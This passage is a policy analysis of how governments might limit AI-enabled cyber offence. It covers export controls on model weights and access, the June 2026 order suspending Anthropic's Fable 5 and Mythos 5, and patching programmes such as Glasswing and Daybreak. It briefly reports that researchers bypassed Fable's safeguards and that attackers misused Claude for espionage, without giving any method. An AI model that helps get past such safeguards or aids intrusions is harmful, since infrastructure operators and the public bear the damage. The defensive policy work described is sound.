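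Automated systems can also apply a purpose test to conversations with an AI model. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) includes instructions for an AI classifier that decides whether a conversation involves chemical weapons under the Convention. Chemistry for permitted purposes passes if it contains no attack guidance. Practical help with making or delivering a weapon fails, even if the user calls the request research or a hypothetical question. The classifier therefore relies on content when the stated purpose is doubtful. A cyber version would be harder to write, because a tester and an attacker may need the same exploit.

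Drafters could similarly combine a general purpose test with a short list of configurations that count as weapons unless the holder proves otherwise. The list would work like Schedule 1 but describe features, so it would not go out of date whenever a developer released a new model. It might include an agent that spreads by itself to computers without their owners' permission, or one that holds working passwords for another country's power grid. Governments would still have to agree on which purposes to prohibit. Damage to critical infrastructure, which the 2015 norms already address, is the most likely starting point.

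## The case for withholding the models: export controls on weights and access

A test of purpose applies to people who already have an AI system, and by then it may be impossible to take back. Supporters of export controls want to act earlier, when a company sells a model, gives customers access to it or transfers its weights. Governments already license sales of machine tools, aircraft parts and advanced chips, and they could license models without a new treaty or an agreed definition of a cyber weapon. The United States has tried this twice, first with a general rule that it never enforced and then with a letter to a single company.

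### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for dual-use goods under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the country, the customer and the intended use. For example, a machine tool that needs a licence for export to China may not need one for Canada.

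Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. An engineer who emails a controlled design to Germany has exported it. Showing the design to a German colleague in Ohio is also an export, because American rules treat it as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. According to Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, this rule is why nationality mattered so much in the June 2026 case described below.

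BIS can also privately notify a company by letter that certain transactions now need a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without public consultation. The department has used them fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), and a public rule often follows.

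### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS added model weights to its list of controlled items for the first time. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) begins its argument with an intelligence assessment that AI models could support powerful offensive cyber operations and help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction. Officials also said that exporting any advanced model raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country.

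The control covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, unless the developer had published those weights. Sending them to anyone in any country would have required a licence. Officials would have weighed the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient accepted. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes an exception for companies based in allied and partner countries.

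Like the threshold in the 2023 executive order, this one measured the computing power used in training, so it could miss a small model that was good at hacking. The exemption for published weights was hard to avoid, but it left the models that are hardest to control unrestricted.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, but no one enforced it.

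### Eighteen days in June 2026

By then, Anthropic was offering Mythos Preview, the model it had held back in April, only to selected companies, many of them operators of critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government up to thirty days before release. A week later, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, the public version, passed risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed, went to a limited group.

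Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic on Friday 12 June. The company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter followed a report that researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, a problem that officials considered grave and Anthropic considered minor.

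Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- **Emerging technology.** The 2018 act lets the department put interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- **Military intelligence.** BIS may require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

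According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the concern stated in the letter was that those services might use the models. But Lutnick applied a provision about a few named countries to nearly everyone who was not American, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer that evening, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it and the US government, among others, had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

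More than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order that weekend. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for the evidence and criteria behind it. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike the order down. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claim that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control act.

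Lutnick began to ease the requirement on 26 June, with a second letter that let Anthropic's foreign employees and "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. The company described these partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained under export control. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Legion then dropped its case, as Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

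### Why remote use was a new kind of export

A customer who uses Fable sends questions to a server and gets answers back, but never receives the model's weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that giving someone remote use of software was not an export, as long as the software's source code and underlying technology were not transferred. Mayer Brown notes that industry has relied on those opinions ever since. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use under export control, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked the power to do so.

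The best argument for the government's position rests on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a great many questions. If access lets a rival copy much of what a model can do, granting access arguably hands over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. BIS has said that potential access to a technology does not by itself release it. The deemed-export rule also excludes compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes work out the original code.

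Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a narrower theory, under which a single answer might be controlled technology if it contained information necessary for something already on the control list, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking certain answers, but to justify blocking every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work. A control on the weights alone would have had a stronger legal basis, but it would have affected only the company's foreign staff, possibly including people needed to repair the safeguards.

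This legal question would also arise in any agreement among states, because most customers use the strongest models remotely. A pact that covered only the transfer of weights would leave the most common form of access unregulated.

### Chips and rented computing

The United States both loosened and tightened its controls on computing power during 2026. In January BIS began deciding case by case on licences to sell certain advanced chips to China, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Sales to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, and buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users.

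Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been able to rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. A BIS rule in force since 19 November restricts this by requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia or other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). TechCrunch estimates that the limit equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (cited in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Data centres already above it have ninety days to obtain a licence. BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

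WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to do all of this, since the Remote Access Security Act has not yet become law. Like the June letter, the approach treats a service as something the government can license.

The same November rule removed the 2025 entry for model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirmed on 1 December. The United States therefore ended the year with a published limit on rented chips but none on models as such, for which it relied on the voluntary scheme, backed by the possibility of another letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

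Limits on computing power do more to slow the training of new models than to prevent attacks with existing ones. The Toronto worm needed only one processor, and 750 chips could run a great many intrusions at once.

### What withholding buys

The best reason to withhold a model is to give defenders time. If a model can find zero-days, and the companies that write operating systems and run power grids get it months before anyone else, they can repair flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. Even Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), which opposes lasting access restrictions, accepts that a temporary one may have been right for Mythos. It cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, which is roughly the head start a successful control could give defenders. A browser maker can patch its software in that time,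 but a water company with fifteen-year-old pump controllers may need longer.

Controls can also keep the strongest tools away from criminals and hostile intelligence services, or at least make these groups work harder. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude through accounts that Anthropic could monitor and close. If they had held the weights, Anthropic could not have monitored their use or cut them off. The benefit is greatest against criminal groups, which seldom have the money or the chips to train a frontier model. A Chinese intelligence service can use models from Chinese developers, so it loses only the difference in quality when an American model is withheld.

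Supporters can also point out that export controls work. Lutnick's letter stopped two models from reaching customers within hours, which no red line has yet done. The effect went beyond Anthropic. On 26 June another American developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and called this a short-term step. Only a handful of companies make the strongest models, so they are easier to supervise than thousands of hackers. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law.

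### Why critics think it fails

The most common objection is that the capability will spread anyway. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that U.S. export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Anthropic said that other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what had alarmed the government. The four members of Congress asked in their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether unrestricted open-weight models had similar abilities and whether the department had tested every model by one standard.

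The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn (2026) quotes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, compares the controls to the failed American limits on encryption in the 1990s. American companies shipped weakened software abroad while strong encryption spread online, and the government gave up most of the limits by 2000. The comparison is only partly fair, because a good programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, but nobody can train a frontier model without a large stock of advanced chips. Controls on models may therefore last longer, but only until someone publishes weights of equal quality.

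Theft and copying are separate problems from licensed exports. The 2025 rule would have required foreign recipients to protect the weights they received, but weights stolen from a server in California would have fallen outside its licensing system. Distillation copies a model's abilities by questioning it systematically, without stealing the weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. Controls on access address distillation, provided that the company knows who its customers are.

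Users' nationality is hard to establish. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that companies might have to check every route to a model, including office software and automated agents that send it requests in the background. Nationality is also a poor predictor of who is dangerous. The check would admit a Russian officer working through an American front company but block a Canadian engineer who defends a Toronto hospital from cyberattacks.

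Much of the harm from the June order fell on allies. It treated Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable, the same as Russia. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called it "cartoonish" that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar the British from American models. The Stimson Center warned that countries might turn to Chinese AI instead. In India, Kohli (2026) took the episode as proof that a country needs its own AI in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*. Christakis (2026) replied in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was certainly not a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe. That may be right, but a company that lost its tools overnight has reason to plan for a repeat, whatever the motive was.

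The order also took the models away from defenders. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings behind the order and called the response "an own goal". The exemption of 26 June partly addressed this complaint, but it covered only American organisations, and British utilities run much of the same software as American ones.

The June export order also raises the question of who decides to impose such controls, and on what evidence. Kessler said that the letter had not gone through a review by other departments and did not need to. Nobody published criteria for imposing or lifting the control. Many observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had tried to bar the company from government work. In August a federal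 judge ruled that those earlier measures were largely unlawful and retaliatory, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. Her ruling did not concern the export order, and nobody has shown that the order was also retaliation. But because the letter was secret and had no published criteria, foreign governments cannot tell whether it was a security measure.

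### From a national control to an agreement

Allies could start by adopting the same control. They would need a common threshold, common rules for checking customers, and an agreement to accept one another's licences, so that a model cleared in Washington would not need clearing again in London. The 2025 exception for companies in allied countries would have been a one-sided version of this, since Washington alone chose the countries and could have changed the list. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an obvious place to negotiate and has controlled some intrusion software since 2013, but it works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could block any change. The United States bypassed Wassenaar on chipmaking machines by persuading the Netherlands and Japan to introduce similar controls in 2023. Few countries have frontier developers, so a small group might be enough for models too, except that China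 would be outside it.

An understanding with China would have to be narrower. The two governments could agree to keep the most dangerous models from criminals and terrorists. Each would make its developers screen customers, guard their weights and report thefts, and would warn the other when a stolen model turned up. The closest precedent is Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups and to maintain export controls for that purpose. It passed unanimously and did not require the nuclear powers to give up their own weapons.

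Such an understanding faces two obstacles. Lutnick justified the June control by citing the danger from Chinese military intelligence, so the American policy targets the government whose help the understanding would need. Several of China's leading developers also publish their weights, so anyone, including criminals, can obtain the models. Beijing would have to restrain companies that attract customers around the world by publishing weights, and American developers that do so would face the same demand.

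The most ambitious idea is a bargain like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let inspectors check their reactors. In return they get help with nuclear energy, and the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the treaty promise to negotiate on disarmament. In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a version for AI called "Chips for Peace", after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI among themselves and work together to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules.

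Countries with frontier models might offer other countries early use of them for cyber defence. The recipients would promise not to use the models for attacks, not to pass them on, and to prosecute criminals who misuse them. If access is remote, the company hosting a model can see what a customer asks for and can end the service in seconds. Nuclear exporters never had this control. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and Canada had no means of turning the reactor off.

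Recipients would dislike the supplier's power to suspend access. After June 2026, any government would want written grounds for suspension, a notice period and a way to appeal. It would also worry about what the supplier could learn. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for thirty days to catch misuse, so a foreign electricity company that used the model to look for flaws in its own systems would leave a record of those flaws with an American firm.

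Open-weight models also make the offer less attractive. A country that wanted nuclear power had few suppliers, but one that wants help with cyber defence can download a model only months behind the best without promising anything in return. The supplier would see only how a recipient used the supplied model, so an army could use that model to defend its networks and a downloaded one to attack.

Many states complain that the nuclear powers kept their arsenals and neglected their promise to disarm. An agreement to restrict AI models would draw the same complaint from the start if American and Chinese intelligence services kept the strongest models and accepted no limits on their own use of them. In return for accepting the restrictions, other countries could reasonably ask the United States and China to promise to leave foreign power grids and hospitals alone.

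## The case for defence and resilience instead of limits

Critics of withholding AI models usually want governments to put the money and diplomatic effort into repairing software before attackers find its flaws instead, and into helping hospitals, utilities and public offices keep working when an attack succeeds.

### Why repair might work better

Governments can secretly break an agreement to limit offensive cyber software, and criminals will not join one. Even if everyone complied, the security flaws that attacks rely on would remain for a later attacker to use. Repairing a flaw prevents criminals, spies and stray AI agents from exploiting it, and nobody has to identify them or trust their promises.

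The Stimson Center adds that governments have limited money and attention, and that keeping models from bad actors may draw both away from patching. It expects similar models to be common soon anyway, so it would use the time to prepare. In August 2026 OpenAI made a related appeal, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which more than 150 organisations joined. It describes a "limited window" in which defenders can use AI to fix weaknesses that have built up over years.

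The argument depends on advantages that defenders have over attackers. A company that writes a program has its source code, while an attacker often has only the finished product. The company can also have a model search the code before release, when no customer is exposed. After release, one repair can protect every copy whose owner installs it. If developers remove flaws faster than they add them, attackers will have fewer left to find.

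The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* points out that a system designed and run by an ideal defender would have no vulnerabilities, so even an ideal attacker could not break in. But it also predicts many dramatic incidents unless security practices change a great deal. Researchers have not settled which side AI will help more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments from the literature for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one.

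### What slows repair

After a software flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real and write a patch that breaks nothing else, and then everyone who runs the program has to install it. WannaCry did so much damage because many organisations had not installed the patch for the flaw it used.

A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what changed. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, put the average time to exploit a flaw at five days in 2023, compared with 63 days in 2018–19. AI could shorten that time further, as the Toronto worm's use of newly published advisories suggests.

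Hospitals and utilities cannot always install a patch within days. A hospital scanner may run an operating system whose maker no longer supports it, and updating a pump controller may mean stopping the pumps. Much of the world's software also relies on open-source code, and some of the volunteers who maintained it have moved on. Axios's *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that operators of critical services have long lacked the budget, staff and time for cyber defence.

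An example shows how much delays in repairing flaws and installing patches matter. Suppose every hospital in a country runs a program with 1,000 serious flaws that current AI models can find. The program's developers get a strong model 26 weeks before attackers do. The model finds 50 flaws a week, but the developers can repair only ten. Half the hospitals install each patch four weeks after its release, and the other half take a year.

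After the 26 weeks, the developers know about all 1,000 flaws and have repaired 260. The faster hospitals have installed the 220 patches that are at least four weeks old, while the slower ones have installed none.

| What changes | Flaws still open at faster hospitals | Flaws still open at slower hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 780 | 1,000 |
| The model finds 100 flaws a week | 780 | 1,000 |
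| Developers repair 20 flaws a week | 560 | 1,000 |
| Slower hospitals also install within four weeks | 780 | 780 |
| Faster repair and faster installation together | 560 | 560 |

A better model makes no difference here, because the developers already know about more flaws than they can fix.

Suppose an attacker finds five of the 1,000 flaws at random, and any one that is still open is enough to break in. At a hospital with only 560 flaws open, the chance that at least one of the five works is about 98 percent. With 50 open, it falls to 23 percent. Repair gives little protection until it is nearly complete, so in the meantime hospitals need other defences, such as separated networks and backups.

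Repairing flaws may help defenders more than it would if models searched for them at random. If an attacker's model tends to find the same flaws as the defender's, the first few hundred repairs will remove the ones the attacker was most likely to use.

### What DARPA's contest measured

The best controlled evidence that AI can repair software comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run from 2023 to 2025 by DARPA, the American military's research agency. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects. Seven teams, chosen from about ninety, entered systems that had to find the flaws and write patches without human help.

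DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. Teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes and spent about $152 per task. In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. According to CyberScoop, they patched 11 of the 12 flaws in Java code but none of the six in C, an older language used for most operating systems and much industrial equipment. Six flaws is a small sample, but hospitals and utilities most need help with C code. *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the contest, also found unresolved technical limitations.

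The contest did not test whether maintainers would accept the patches or how long users would take to install them. DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open-source. This helps defenders, but attackers can also download the systems and use only the part that finds flaws.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried the defence-first approach on working software through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, about fifty at first, early use of Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

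Volunteer maintainers of open-source software had a harder time keeping up with patches. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and independent security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 findings that the model had rated serious. Of those checked, about 91 percent were real flaws, and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

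Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, since its usual 90-day deadline had not yet passed. But in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the data and criticised the company for withholding the details that would let others check it.

The gap between findings and fixes had widened by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an outside count by a security firm, found that Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. The record had gained almost 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes. The total exaggerates the failure because it counts candidates, Anthropic's (2026) term for suspected flaws before anyone has checked them. VulnCheck also traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes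 in the company's record.

Attackers had used only two of those 442 flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic oversold the danger. But a successful repair programme would also result in few attacks, so the count is consistent with either explanation.

Automatic scanning can add to maintainers' work. When Anthropic began sending findings directly to projects through a free service, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had to assess 34 reports. They rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had nine left to check.

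Companies that own their code did better, though by less than the Firefox example suggests. Anthropic said in October that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* ("Anthropic widens access to its most powerful models") adds that only 33 organisations supplied figures and there had been just over 9,300 patches. That is about one patch for every fourteen flaws, although a single patch can close several.

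From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious software flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company says that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so an unrepaired flaw is unlikely to stay secret for months. A shorter deadline puts pressure on negligent companies, but it does not give volunteer maintainers more time to make repairs. Anthropic will negotiate separate timelines for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

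### Daybreak and trusted access

OpenAI has shared its models more widely. Its Daybreak programme, which began in May 2026, uses trusted access, which gives vetted users stronger cyber functions than the public gets. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks, such as testing whether an exploit works. By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

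That month the company committed $1 billion over six months to subsidised access, training and technical help, beginning in the United States. Water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers have priority. After attacks on American water systems earlier in the year, OpenAI had offered affected states and utilities free use of its models and technical assistance. It says state and utility teams used these to test and install fixes without interrupting the water supply.

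These figures measure access and spending, and OpenAI has not published a count of repairs to compare with Glasswing's. Much of the $1 billion will pay for OpenAI's own products. A small water company may get more from an engineer who can install patches than from a model that finds more flaws, so the training may be the most useful part. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project is closer to what maintainers have asked for. ITPro reports that the project aims to help open-source projects fix the flaws that are found, and that more than thirty, including curl and Python, have agreed to take part.

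### What governments could pay for

Early access is the cheapest part of a defence-first policy because developers provide it. Most other parts need public money or new laws.

Funding could go to repair, the slow stage in the hospital example. *Operation Patchlight* (2025), from the American think tank Institute for Progress, proposes using AI to repair the open-source code that hospitals, power grids and banks rely on. Paying maintainers to review the patches would matter as much as paying for the AI, since many already receive more reports than they can read.

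Rewriting old code in safer languages could prevent whole classes of flaws. Programs in C can read or overwrite memory they should not touch, and attackers have exploited this for decades. Newer languages such as Rust rule out most of these errors. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 to 24 percent of the vulnerabilities in Android over six years, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in safer languages. AI could speed up the translation of old code, but someone would have to check that the new program behaves like the old one, and a power company will not replace a working controller without that check.

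Liability would make software companies pay for some of the harm caused by flaws in their products, which would give them a reason to fix those flaws sooner. The European Union has moved in this direction with its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which from December 2027 will require makers of digital products to supply security updates, generally for at least five years. Lawmakers have to exempt unpaid volunteers, or some will stop publishing their code.

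Drills prepare organisations for attacks that get past their defences. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. A utility that has lost its manual controls, or the staff who know how to use them, could not do the same.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains several of these measures. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a clearinghouse with industry to prevent several teams from scanning the same software, confirm the flaws they find and coordinate the patches. Agencies must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI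 security tools.

The executive order's voluntary scheme for early access rules out compulsory licensing, and the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count. Developers can show such a model to the government before they release it to other trusted partners. The order allows thirty days for this, down from ninety in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). It sets no minimum time for those partners to use the model before general release, although they have to make the repairs.

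The order provides no new money. Officials must look for existing grants that could support AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities, though detection is already the fast part of the process. The Stimson Center calls the order's provisions on security practice vague, and notes that the administration has proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027. Under the order, CISA is supposed to help hospitals and utilities.

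### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have no company like Anthropic or OpenAI to ask. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), written in early June, describes Glasswing's named partners as mainly American technology companies and banks. Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had offered their models to the European Union, but most other countries were left out.

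Middle powers could align with the United States or China in return for access to AI models, but Chatham House warns that this does not guarantee access in a crisis. Nine days after it published the warning, the American export order cut off even close allies. Chatham House recommends that middle powers coordinate instead, including through rapid-response teams that can cross borders, shared threat information and emergency backchannels through countries such as Switzerland, Singapore and Britain. Governments that negotiate as a group could also press developers for access, since the developers want their business.

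Poorer states need more basic help, because a ministry with no security staff gains little from a list of flaws in its systems. Patches for widely used software reach these states for free, so funding repairs to open-source projects may help them more than a subsidised account with an American company. They would still need people to install the patches.

### Whether defence can replace agreement

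Defenders get a head start only if someone keeps the model from attackers for a while. Anthropic withheld Mythos because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. OpenAI has said that it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", according to CyberScoop, but it vets the users of its strongest tools. Glasswing and Daybreak therefore rely on restrictions, although companies rather than governments impose most of them. Anthropic now vets members of its least restricted tier together with the US government.

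A company's restriction works only until a competitor releases something similar. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, expected in *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) that models as capable as Mythos would circulate widely within six to nine months. If the main countries developing such models agreed to delay publishing the weights, defenders would have more time. The delay would only have to last until repairs were finished, so governments might accept it more readily than a permanent ban. The slower hospitals in the example would need more than a year.

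Resilience is also less effective against states than against criminals. A criminal who cannot get into one hospital will usually try another, but an intelligence service that wants a particular network can keep trying for years. It can steal passwords, recruit an employee or tamper with a supplier's updates, as the NotPetya attackers did. None of these methods requires a flaw that a model could find in the victim's own code. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord cites a warning from agencies in ten countries that China-linked hackers route their attacks through large networks of compromised devices, so a country's defences also depend on equipment owned by others.

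Intelligence services can no longer use a software flaw once it is patched, so governments that want both defence and offence face a conflict. The NSA helps to run the new American clearinghouse but also spies on foreign networks, and US policy lets agencies keep some flaws secret. A European software company might therefore hesitate to report an unpatched flaw to the clearinghouse.

Better defences could make limits easier to accept, because a government that expects its power grid to survive a violation can sign an agreement it cannot fully verify. But defences can also make a rival seem more dangerous. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, each feared that a well-defended rival would be more willing to strike first. Hardening only one side's networks could raise a similar fear. Software repair is less threatening, because a patch for a common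 program protects Chinese and American hospitals alike.

Patching also needs international protection, because it only works if people trust their updates. States could extend the 2015 norm protecting computer emergency response teams to cover the servers and maintainers that distribute patches. Every government whose hospitals depend on those patches would have a reason to comply.

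## What the leading cyber powers say and will accept

Delaying the release of model weights, like every other limit proposed so far, would need the consent of governments that run cyber operations. Most of them say they favour restraint, but their conduct and the few texts they have signed are a better guide to the limits they would accept.

### What each government says and does

The United States accepts limits on AI models that it can set and lift alone, as the June 2026 export order showed, but it is much less willing to share those decisions. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" means "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)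 His officials had already begun discussing safeguards with China, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

The United States also plans to use AI in its own cyber operations. Its March 2026 cyber strategy covers disrupting enemy networks as well as defence, and the press has reported that intelligence agencies use frontier models. In August the administration issued a memorandum on private cyber operations. If companies carry out operations, a commitment that binds only the military and intelligence agencies would leave some American operations unrestricted.

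China's leaders speak more warmly of international rules. In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping said China and the United States should coordinate to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which soon had 37 members, most of them developing countries. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American non-profit that warns of catastrophe from AI, collects similar statements by Chinese leaders. None of these statements commits China to anything on hacking.

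China's conduct is closer to America's than its public statements suggest. In February 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had hidden in the networks of American infrastructure companies, in some cases for at least five years. China denied it, and in 2025 accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's standard time. In March 2026 it protested against American plans to use AI in cyber operations. But since 2021 Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, so officials learn of many flaws before anyone has fixed them. China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on developing them.

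Of the leading cyber powers, Russia asks for the most new international law. In 2023, with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria, it circulated an outline of a UN convention on information security. Western governments distrust the proposal, partly because Russia's idea of information security includes control over what people read. They also point to Russia's record. An hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems that Ukrainians relied on, which also cut off operators' remote control of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the attack.

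In Shenzhen, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration that nuclear war must never be fought. It announced no arms-control talks, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Britain prefers voluntary rules and has given a legal reason for keeping its freedom to act. In 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that international law contained no separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty by computer, beyond the ban on intervention. On that view, entering a foreign network is not unlawful in itself. Britain has a National Cyber Force for offensive operations, which under its published principles should be accountable, precise and calibrated. Britain and France lead the Pall Mall Process, which in 2025 produced a voluntary code for governments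 on commercial hacking tools. The code addresses the market that supplies many states but does not cover the tools that British agencies build for themselves.

The European Union comes closest to a binding rule on capability. Its AI Act requires developers who sell the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists cyber offence as one of them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who fail to comply. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and EU treaties leave national security to the member states, several of which run offensive cyber units. The EU therefore cannot restrict how a French or Dutch intelligence service uses the same technology.

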